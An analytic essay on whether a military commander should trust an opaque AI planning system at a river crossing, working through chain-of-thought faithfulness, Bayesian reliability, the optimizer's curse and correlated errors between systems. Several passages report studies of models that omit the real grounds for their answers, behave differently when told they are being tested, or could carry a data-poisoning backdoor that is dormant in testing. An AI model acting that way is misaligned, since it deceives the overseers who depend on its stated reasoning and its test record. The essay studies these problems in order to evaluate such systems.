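The reliabilists seem right that justification doesn't always require understanding. If it did, nobody could justifiably take most medicines. But on Durán's definition, the commander would be justified in following a reliable system even if she had no evidence that it was reliable. That is too lenient for an order that will kill about 80 people. A commander who followed an untested system that turned out to be good would have been lucky. She needs evidence of reliability. Aspirin had that evidence because researchers had tried it on patients much like the next one, but no one can run a comparable trial on river crossings.

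A high accuracy score is not enough to make an algorithm reliable either, Durán argues. In 2016 two computer scientists trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminals and non-criminals, and they reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had evidently found some real pattern in the original data. Durán still denies that its classification could justify believing that a man was a criminal, since facial traits are no evidence of crime. For him, reliability also depends on sound scientific practice and on scrutiny by people who know the subject.

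Suppose the people who write an army's exercises like to put the main attack at a river, because defending a river makes good training. A system tested on those exercises could score well by predicting river attacks and still be useless against a real enemy. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines reliability by the kinds of cases in which people use a system. By that definition, the exercise scores would be very weak evidence that the system is reliable in war.

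An explanation could have exposed the problem. If the commander learned that the system was responding to the mere presence of a river, she would discount its record. Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of explainable AI might criticise the face classifier in a similar way, by showing that it took no account of anything scientifically relevant. So explanations can matter even if reliabilism is true, because they are evidence about whether a source is reliable. The commander can do without one if the system has a long record against real enemies in similar situations. The thinner that record, the more she loses by not knowing the grounds for the recommendation.

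Simpson thinks the medical objections to opacity have less force in war. A patient who wants to know the reasons for a system's advice may refuse it and accept worse odds, since it is his own life, but a commander may not make that choice for her soldiers. If a system's plans achieve the objective at lower risk, "and this is known within their military", Simpson says she has a duty to follow them. (Whether the soldiers themselves are owed reasons is a separate question.) His argument depends mainly on that knowledge, which nobody has at the crossing.

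### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Explainable AI is the attempt to build systems that explain their outputs in terms people can understand. In older methods, a second program approximates the system's behaviour, for instance by highlighting the parts of an X-ray that most affected a diagnosis. Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. If the chain of thought faithfully recorded what produced the answer, the commander could read the actual grounds for the recommendation, and much of the problem would disappear.

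Researchers test faithfulness by giving a model an exam question with a hint at the answer, finding cases where the hint changes the model's answer, and checking whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models inventing a derivation that leads to the hinted answer. It also describes silent corrections, where a model makes a mistake in its written steps but still gets the right answer, so something other than those steps must have produced it.

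Some of the evidence is more favorable. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), an earlier comparison found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though it tested only one kind of hint, and faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. That is mildly encouraging for military planning, which is hard enough that a model may well need to reason in writing. But the same paper cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and a commander reading the text could not easily tell where that point was. Most of these tests also use exam questions with planted hints, so the 20% can't be taken as the rate at which a planning system would disclose its real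 grounds.

*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes a more direct test, which is to change the factors described as decisive in a chain of thought and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the brigade's system cited bridging equipment on the far bank, the staff could delete the equipment from the inputs and rerun the system. If it still recommended holding the crossing, the equipment was probably not decisive, although the system might have had other sufficient grounds that it did not mention.

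### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An unfaithful explanation might still be useful if it helped people to tell good advice from bad. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on people who could follow an explanation but could not check the answer themselves, which is close to the commander's position. They showed high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam along with a model's answers, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct judgment of whether the model was right. Each of five groups saw something different. Their published figures imply these rates of acceptance:

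| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and full chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments really help. Their data seem more favorable to the chain of thought than that. It raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two, and overall accuracy was 60% both with it and with the two-sided arguments. The groups also had only 25 people each, and the gap between 53% and 47% is about six judgments in a hundred. But only the two-sided arguments made people reject noticeably more wrong answers,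 and at the crossing, following wrong advice loses more soldiers than refusing right advice. Even with those arguments, only 59% of the answers people accepted were right. A commander who judged no better than that would lose fewer soldiers by refusing every time, because 59% is below her threshold of 68%.

Whether an explanation helps depends heavily on the kind of task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages. Seeing its answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Adding its explanation left accuracy at 49% but made them more confident. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, however, people who saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. Those who saw the explanation also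 did better than the model, which got 60% right, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

This is probably because someone reading a logic question can check each step of the explanation against the text, whereas a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check. Results from medicine fit this only partly. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the relevant parts of chest X-rays made radiologists working with an AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate, and better at overruling it when it was wrong. But *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

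The human planner whom the machine replaced might not have explained his own thinking faithfully either. Hatherley and colleagues note that experts' explanations often fail to match how they reached their judgments, and the planner may have had a hunch about the crossing before he noticed the bridging equipment. That would not have mattered to the commander, because she could have sent someone to look at the far bank. An explanation from the system can be useful in the same way if it names something she can check. Bridging equipment is a reason to expect an attack whether a planner or a system points it out, though finding it would not show that the system's forecast was sound, because the forecast might have rested on decoys.

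### Sherman's trust in Grant

Sherman obeyed Grant at Vicksburg although he expected disaster, and Hill and Blair present him as a forerunner of the commander with an opaque AI system. Grant planned to march his army between two enemy forces and cross the Mississippi without a protected line of retreat. Sherman thought this would put the army in a position that an enemy would gladly spend a year manoeuvring to get it into.

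But Grant's plan was not opaque. Sherman knew what it was meant to achieve and could say exactly what was wrong with it. He could put his objections to Grant and hear the answer. He disagreed with the plan, which explanations do not always resolve, and he went along with it because he trusted Grant's judgment over his own. He was also carrying out a decision that Grant had already made and would answer for. The brigade commander has doubts like Sherman's, but she has to make the decision and answer for it herself.

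Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on psychological research that separates performance trust, the belief that someone is capable and reliable, from moral trust, the belief that they are sincere and ethical. He argues that trust has never required transparency, because people trust one another without seeing into one another's minds. That seems right, but people usually trust each other in both ways at once. Sherman could believe that Grant was a capable general, and also that he meant what he said and would not sacrifice the army needlessly. A good record can give the commander performance trust in a system, but unless someone has checked the system's objective, she has no reason to think it counts the company's deaths as a loss.

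Disagreement with a trusted person is also informative. If Grant heard Sherman's objection and held to his plan, Sherman learned that a capable general had considered it and found it insufficient. The commander could type her staff's objection into a system built on a language model, but *Opening the Black Box* reports that such models often accept a user's mistaken premises even when they have the correct information, and then write plausible reasons for accepting them. If the system dropped its recommendation, she would not know whether it had found a mistake or changed its answer only because she objected.

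Wood thinks familiarity can largely take the place of an explanation. Pilots and tank commanders who use a machine every day often sense that something is wrong before they can say what, and a dog's owner may trust it more than an animal psychologist would. The comparison works best for machines that stay mostly the same, such as aircraft, but a decision-support system may change. The commander is also unlikely to have used any version of the system before when deciding whether to sacrifice troops.

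Planning systems do have one advantage over generals, which is that an army can test them repeatedly. It can run a fixed version of a system on a thousand problems, including ones designed to fool it, and count the mistakes, whereas nobody could run the Vicksburg campaign a thousand times to see how often Grant's judgment held up.

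## How likely the system is to be right

Suppose the army has run such a test on 1,000 old and simulated withdrawals, each with a crossing that the staff thought unimportant. The brigade's system had to forecast whether the main attack would come there, and it was right 94.5% of the time. That figure is above the commander's threshold of 0.68, but it doesn't show that the current forecast meets the threshold, because most of the correct answers were forecasts of no attack and the system is now forecasting an attack.

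### From general accuracy to this piece of advice

The commander needs three figures to work out the chance that a warning is right. The base rate is how often the main attack comes at a crossing the staff has dismissed, whether or not the system gives a warning. The detection rate is how often the system warns when the attack is coming there. The false-alarm rate is how often it warns when the attack is going somewhere else.

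If the base rate is 10% and the detection rate is 90%, the attack comes at 100 of the 1,000 crossings, and the system warns of 90 of them. At the other 900, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces 45 false warnings. So 90 of the 135 warnings are right, a proportion of 0.67, which is just short of her threshold even though the system's overall accuracy is 94.5%. A program that always answered "no attack here" would be 90% accurate on the same test but would never warn of an attack.

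The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *r* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a warning is right is

*p* = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

| False-alarm rate | True warnings | False warnings | Overall accuracy | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 180 | 81% | 0.33 |
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 94.5% | 0.67 |
| 3% | 90 | 27 | 96.3% | 0.77 |

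Only the system in the last row passes the threshold, and the break-even false-alarm rate is about 4.6%. Following the advice of the system in the first row leads to about 227 expected deaths, compared with about 93 for refusing it, even though most people would call its 81% accuracy fairly good.

The base rate matters as much as anything about the software. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probability that the system is right is 0.82 if the base rate is 20%, but 0.49 if it is 5%. A good staff rarely dismisses the place where the attack comes, so the better the staff, the less likely the system is to be right when it contradicts them. The 10% base rate already reflects the intelligence officer's opinion, though, so the commander would be counting it twice if she lowered her confidence in the system again because he disagrees.

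Even a very accurate test can give a warning that is probably wrong. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in an experimental blood-screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her result indicated one of the disorders the programme screened for, which affects about one baby in 250,000. The paper puts the test's false-alarm rate at 1 in 14,000, yet the chance that she had the disorder was only about 5%. Attacks at dismissed crossings are far more common than that disorder, but no forecaster of enemy attacks will have a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 14,000.

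The system may print its own probability. If it is well calibrated, the claims it gives 80% come true 80% of the time. But a system can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be far too confident when the staff disagrees with it. Suppose it makes 1,000 forecasts at 80%. The staff agrees with 800 of them, and 720 of those come true. The staff disagrees with the other 200, and 80 of those come true. Overall, 80% of the forecasts come true, but when the staff disagrees, as at the crossing, only 40% do.

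*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a guide to these systems for commanders, suggests that a system could report that unrest followed in 90% of the cases where it had seen certain indicators, instead of saying "there is a 90% chance of an uprising". The commander could then ask how many cases there were, and in how many of them the staff had expected something else.

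### How many trials it takes

At the crossing, the choice depends on whether the false-alarm rate is 3% or 5%, and telling those rates apart takes a lot of testing.

Surgeons have a rule of thumb for interpreting a record with no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was a response to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of operations. If there are no failures in *n* trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A system with failure rate *f* gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *f* is roughly 3/*n*. If the failure rate were higher than that, a clean record would be very unlikely.

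After 30 trials without a false alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%, and at that rate a warning has only an even chance of being right. To bring the upper limit below 4.6%, the army would need about 65 trials without a false alarm, or about 100 with one. All of these must be cases where the attack went elsewhere. To measure the detection rate, the army needs cases where the attack came at the dismissed crossing. With a base rate of 10%, it would have to collect 300 withdrawals to get 30 such cases.

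The figure to put into Bayes' rule, however, is the best single estimate, not the upper limit. Winkler and colleagues, who recommend being candid rather than conservative, point out that using the upper limit in the baby's case would have cut the chance of disease from about 5% to under 2%. A cautious estimate of the test's quality would therefore have made the parents' worry look less justified. Assuming the worst about the system is not the safe course for the commander either, because it pushes her towards refusing, and refusing can also kill people.

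Her best estimate of the false-alarm rate depends on what she believed before the trials. If she began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 30 clean trials bring her estimate down to 1 in 32, or about 3%. The chance that the warning is right is then 0.76, and she should follow it. If instead similar systems have had false-alarm rates of around 20%, and she gives that experience the weight of ten trials, she has in effect 2 false alarms in 40 trials, or 5%. The chance is then back to 0.67, and she should refuse. Winkler and colleagues would favour the second approach, because they think people nearly always know something beforehand and ought to use it. Even so, it is uncomfortable that the same 30 trials can support either order.

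This assumes that the trials are independent. Thirty runs of one exercise, with the same map and the same officer playing the enemy, are closer to one trial than to thirty. The count also applies to only one version of the software, so it starts again when the developer retrains the system.

### The best of a hundred plans

Besides forecasting an attack, the system scores many plans and shows the commander the one with the highest score. That score tends to be too high, even if each plan's score is right on average, because picking the highest favours plans the system has overrated.

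Suppose each of 100 plans gives the brigade a 70% chance of getting away, and the system's estimates have a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) of five percentage points. Some plans will score 65% and others 75% by luck. The highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high, so the commander will see a plan with an estimated chance of 82% or 83%. If that plan is the one that leaves the company behind and the commander chooses it, about 80 soldiers will die even though the other plans gave the brigade the same chance of getting away.

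Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim (2019) sets out their results and a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winning plan scores at least as high as the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher, so it is overrated by at least as much. If the scores are right on average, the truly best plan is overrated by zero on average, so the winner is overrated by zero or more on average. With three equally good options, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, and with ten, by 1.54. The error grows more slowly after that, and would be about 2.9 standard deviations for the 300 or so plans per problem that the vendors' tools produced in the Air Force's trials.

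Equally good plans are the worst case. When the plans really differ, the best one tends to win on merit. In a correction published in 2007, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the winner is overrated by 0.54, and it is the right choice 73% of the time. If they are two apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. (The original paper had made the curse look much milder, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

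The curse also shrinks when the plans' scores share the same errors, because an error that raises every score equally doesn't change the ranking. But a false forecast of an attack at the crossing raises the scores of plans that defend the crossing relative to the others.

Unorthodox plans are also a particular worry because a system has probably seen less data on them, so its estimates for them should be noisier. Suppose its estimates are off by about two points for 90 ordinary plans and about eight points for ten unorthodox ones. If all 100 plans are equally good, the best score among the ordinary plans will be about five points too high and the best among the unorthodox ones about twelve. The system would then usually recommend an unorthodox plan, which would look just like the brilliant advice that Simpson hopes for.

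Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each score part of the way back towards what one would have expected of such a plan beforehand. If real differences between the plans are about as large as the noise, only half of a plan's lead over the average is real. Noisier estimates should move further, so the correction would count most heavily against the strange plans. As Ben-Haim objects, somebody has to supply the prior expectations and the size of the noise. A planning system's developers could estimate the noise by running their simulation repeatedly, but that would miss any mistake in the simulation itself.

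### What the planning trials measured

The most widely quoted test of AI planning took place in September 2025 at a Nellis Air Force Base centre in Las Vegas. American, Canadian and British operators worked on battle-management problems, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied software. According to the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's courses of action were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of those that people drew up by traditional methods. The people took about 19 minutes, while the software took less than one.

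The comparison favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the project, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The company whose tool scored 97% had normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form its software could use. The operators had about 20 pages to absorb beforehand, and the organisers deliberately put them under time pressure. Most had trained for air operations, while the problems also involved sea, space and electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. Unfamiliar data and time pressure are common in war, so the software's advantage under those conditions may be real. But 97% was the best result among several tools, so it is likely to be too high for the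 same reason as the top score in a group of plans.

The meaning of "viable" matters more. War on the Rocks describes a viable plan as one that could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. Henley's list of factors the software took into account also includes risk, time and routing. The simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand.

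A plan to hold the crossing could easily pass a test like this, because the company can get there in time, it has enough ammunition, and the position suits its weapons. All of that would be true even if the enemy attacked 20 kilometres away. Viability therefore doesn't show the false-alarm rate, and the commander cannot use 97% as her probability that the system is right. It also doesn't show that a plan is better than the alternatives or would lose fewer lives, since taking the company along is viable too.

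Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in an earlier trial in the same series, the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the staff produced three in 16 minutes. A general on the project said that not all of the software's plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. The official account from Air University is more favourable and reports that the software was as accurate as people. It adds that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If one fault caused that many bad recommendations, the errors were probably alike, and a tester whose problems happened not to trigger the fault would have seen few errors.

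The Army War College's experiments involved a language model and were much less formal. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame in July 2025 in which a team of staff officers used Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Donovan's first plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The team took half an hour to notice and nearly lost the game because of the delay. This was a failure of viability in the Nellis sense. A staff can find such a failure by checking the plan against its own stocks, but it has no similar way to check a forecast of the enemy.

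In another exercise that month, students had to recommend a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor the model raised Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason its way to something without precedent in its data. One omission can't support such a general claim, especially since the students also missed Taiwan and nothing in the scenario mentioned it. GPT-4o was also more than a year old by then. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". It does suggest that, at the crossing, a staff and a system working from the same papers may both overlook what the papers leave out.

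### Language models in simulated conflicts

Researchers have run much larger tests of language models making decisions about war. These tests are mostly about whether to start or escalate a war, which is different from deciding where to place a company of soldiers, but they show how consistent the models' judgments are.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early study that put five models through a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions, from negotiation to war. All five were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models and counted the strikes they chose on civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, a difference large enough that one model's record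 is weak evidence of how its replacement will behave.

Even a single model may give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios in many variants. It asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 responses. On questions about escalation, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. Some disagreement may be harmless, because two options can be about equally good. But if the brigade's system behaved like this, the commander might get a recommendation to leave the company that another run would have reversed.

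Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found that models answer differently when told they are being tested, which is a problem for testing. He asked 20 current models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and varied five facts about the war, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from about 21 to 7 with the added sentence, and it fell for every model.

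The sentence also changed which factors most affected the answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. Raising the number of military victims from low to high lowered willingness by 0.33 standard deviations without the sentence but by only 0.12 with it, although the question did not specify whose soldiers they were. The sentence was unusually blunt, and Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. Still, an army that tells a system it is under test may measure a different trade-off between success and lives from the one the system makes in use.

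None of these studies can supply the false-alarm rate the commander needs. Jensen and colleagues provide no correct answers, and Drinkall says that decisions in conflict rarely have one. Whether the attack will come at the crossing does have a correct answer, so it is easier to test in principle. But an army would have to record forecasts and outcomes in exactly this kind of case.

### Why a record weakens in war

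Even a good record shows only how a system performed in the conditions where the army collected it. The framework that Probasco and colleagues propose, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology developed further in 2025, covers a system's scope, its data and how people use it. The first two directly affect how far a record applies to other conditions.

Systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training. A program that learned to find flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany, where the landscape looks different. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. For the brigade, the change might be a new enemy commander, a new kind of bridging vehicle or winter. An operator can sometimes see performance getting worse, but the brigade will not make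 many withdrawals to learn from.

Probasco and colleagues also separate predictions based on physics from predictions about people. Weather forecasters have vast amounts of data and understand the physical laws, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. People's intentions are harder to observe and follow no such laws. Few tactical or operational models that go beyond physics have ever been adequately validated. The system's recommendation at the crossing relies on both kinds of prediction. How long the enemy would need to bridge the river is largely a matter of physics, and the commander can give a lot of weight to a good record on such questions. But the case for leaving the company depends on whether the enemy will choose to build the bridge, which is a question about people.

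Some of that uncertainty cannot be removed. If the enemy commander is still hesitating between the crossing and another route, even a perfect forecaster might put the chance of an attack at the crossing at 50%. Better software would not raise it past 0.68, and a system that showed 90% would be overconfident even if the attack then came.

The enemy can raise the false-alarm rate by setting up decoys or, as War on the Rocks notes, sending spoofed signals. Suppose that in one in ten of the cases where he attacks elsewhere, he stages a deception at the crossing that always fools the system. For the best system in the table, the false-alarm rate would rise from 3% to 12.7%, and the chance that a warning is right would drop from 0.77 to 0.44. The peacetime test measured the false-alarm rate accurately, but nobody in it was trying to cause false alarms. An enemy who has studied the system will also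 prefer to deceive it where the deception does the brigade the most harm.

An attacker might also tamper with the system itself, for instance by corrupting its training data. The result could be a model that behaves normally in testing but differently under particular conditions in use, a risk Rosen and Anderson-Samways include in *AI Decision Support Systems*. A clean record is weak evidence against this kind of tampering, because the attacker would have wanted the system to work normally until those conditions arose. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments, but there is no public evidence of one in a fielded planning system. The commander can hardly estimate how likely one is. CSET has argued that decision makers who turn to AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield take on a new uncertainty about whether the AI will fail.

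A system's objective can be wrong even if nobody has attacked it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how developers can reward something slightly different from what they want, so that a system learns to favour targets that are easy to confirm over ones that matter. A goal can also be right in training but carry over badly to other conditions. In their example, a system rewarded for decisions that fit existing doctrine may do poorly against an enemy who fights irregularly. A planning system could therefore have a low false-alarm rate and still recommend the wrong plan, because the recommendation depends on more than the forecast.

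CSET recommends continuously recertifying units that use these systems and sending performance data to specialists who can judge whether continued use is sensible. That would catch some of the decay. But wartime results are harder to score than test results, because acting on a forecast can change what happens. If the enemy sees the company dug in at the crossing, he may attack somewhere else. The log would then show a false alarm, even though the system may have been right about what the enemy intended before the commander followed its advice.

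## Checking a recommendation without understanding it

The commander can also check the recommendation, even if she never learns how the system reached it. She can put the same problem to a second system or look for signs of the attack the first one predicts.

### Two systems, one problem

Hill and Blair think armies should build trust in opaque systems by comparing them with each other. An army would give the same problem to several systems from separate developers, perhaps with different algorithms or training data. If the answers match closely enough, the army has some reason to trust the recommendation and passes it to the commander. If they conflict, people investigate, because bad data or a fault in one of the systems may be the cause. Computers do the comparing, so it adds little delay.

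The model for this kind of check is field artillery, where two people or computers separately calculate how to aim a gun. The mission goes ahead only if their results match within a set tolerance.

Suppose the brigade has a system with a 90% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, so that only a third of its warnings are right. A second system has the same two rates. If its errors are independent of the first system's, it will repeat 90% of the true warnings and 20% of the false ones. If the two share data or methods, it may repeat far more of the false ones. For 1,000 crossings that the staff has dismissed, the figures are:

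| | True warnings | False warnings | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system alone | 90 | 180 | 0.33 |
| Both warn, with independent errors | 81 | 36 | 0.69 |
| Both warn, and the second repeats 95% of true and 80% of false warnings | 85.5 | 144 | 0.37 |

If the two systems' errors are independent, their agreement raises the probability just above the commander's threshold of 0.68. She should then leave the company, though doing so reduces expected deaths by only about three. If the second system gave no warning, the probability would drop to 0.06 and she could refuse with some confidence.

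If the two systems share errors, their agreement hardly changes the probability that the warning is true. At a probability of 0.37, following the advice leads to about 218 expected deaths and refusing it to about 100. But the commander would see two systems recommending the same sacrifice whether their errors were shared or independent. If the second system repeats 95% of the true warnings, it can repeat no more than 22% of the false ones without the probability falling below her threshold.

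### Why separately built systems make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote software that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

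*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the programmers. Among the 48 programs that passed a first screening, two or more failed on the same case 429 times. If the failures had been independent, about 115 such cases would have been expected. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

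Voting still helped a good deal. On average, a single program failed 387 times, and a group of three voting together failed 131 times. More than two thirds of the possible groups had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure in a million cases. So a second opinion can be well worth having even if it helps much less than a calculation that assumes independent failures would suggest.

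Language models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different developers. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But a planning system would face tempting wrong answers too, and an enemy would plant some of them.

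The pattern holds for recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the main dataset, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. To express the loss, Hossain and colleagues use a formula in which *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ* carry about as much information as

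*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, that comes to 1.4. On a second dataset, about safety, the majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, which was worse than their individual average of 71%.

Errors overlapped much less between these leading models and smaller, weaker ones. An army might therefore do better to buy a less accurate second system that makes different mistakes. At the crossing, a second system with a 70% detection rate and a 30% false-alarm rate would raise the probability to 0.54 if its errors were independent, while the better system that repeats the first one's false alarms raises it to only 0.37.

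Judging pairs of answers is very different from predicting an attack. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) covers a closer task, in which three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 real events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro calls the models "a single oracle with noise". That figure exaggerates the problem, because Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would therefore have perfectly correlated errors. More worrying for the commander, all three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, and two warning systems with that tendency would share false alarms.

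An army could measure the overlap by running both systems on the same past and simulated withdrawals and counting the false alarms they share. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures in software that must almost never fail. The commander's requirement is much looser, and a few dozen false alarms would be enough to tell an overlap of 80% from one of 20%, at least in peacetime.

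In war, the two systems may read the same drone video, and then a good set of decoys will fool both. The artillery check fails in the same way if two soldiers start from the same wrong map reference, because their calculations will match and the shells will still land in the wrong place. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that agreement is good evidence when wrong answers scatter, because then only the right answer attracts many votes. The paper calls the chance that every model settles on the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor", and no measure of agreement can detect a shared error like the one decoys cause. An army that wants independent systems should therefore start by separating their inputs, for instance by giving the second system intercepted signals and patrol reports but no drone video.

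### Whether agreement screens out the best advice

The brigade bought its system partly for advice that nobody else would give, and a rule that requires agreement could remove that advice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a vote among 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote discarded many correct minority answers. The 98.4% figure overstates what the models knew, since 15 guessers would often include a lucky one, and a vote that includes weak models may do worse than the best model even if the models share no errors.

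Suppose the brigade's first system were much better, with a 3% false-alarm rate, so that 77% of its warnings were right. The second system was trained on staff exercises and mostly predicts what officers would predict. It detects only 30% of attacks at crossings the staff has dismissed, but its false-alarm rate is only 2%, and its errors are independent of the first system's. A rule requiring both systems to warn would block 63 of the first system's 90 true warnings. Yet when the second system gives no warning, the probability of an attack falls only from 0.77 to 0.70. The commander should still leave the company, because the second system would probably give no warning even if an attack were coming.

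So the second system's answer is better treated as evidence than as a veto. Hill and Blair want people to examine the disagreement rather than discard the recommendation outright. At the crossing, that could still leave the commander with a prediction she can't inspect and someone who disagrees with it. The comparison is most useful if it helps the staff decide what to examine. For example, they could rerun both systems without the drone video. If the first one then stopped warning, they would know to have someone look more closely at the vehicles in that video.

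The intelligence officer can also give an independent judgment, provided he formed his view without the software. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which shared AI systems reduce the variety of thought that armies need to recognise deception and surprise. They give arguments for this effect but do not measure it. If the officer wrote his estimate with the same model that drives the planning system, his agreement with its recommendation would add very little.

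### Looking for signs of the attack

Hill and Blair also compare disagreement between systems to the way gunners adjust their fire. The first rounds usually miss, so the gunners correct their aim and "fire for effect", at full strength, only when the rounds land close enough. The comparison leaves out the observer who watches where the shells land. When two systems disagree, nobody has yet seen which is closer to the truth. To see that, the commander has to find out what the enemy is doing.

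She can do this without understanding the prediction, because attacking across a river requires preparation. If the system is right, by dawn the enemy should have brought up bridging equipment, moved guns within range of the crossing and sent engineers to examine the banks. The staff should write this list before anyone looks, along with what they expect to see if the attack is going elsewhere. Otherwise they may fit whatever they find to what they already believe. Denning relied on the absence of such signs when he judged that *Tirpitz* was still at anchor.

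Suppose a patrol would find bridging equipment in 80% of the cases where the attack is coming and in 10% of those where it isn't. A sighting would raise the probability of an attack from one third to 80%, and the commander should leave the company behind. If the patrol finds nothing, the probability falls to 10%, and she should take the company along.

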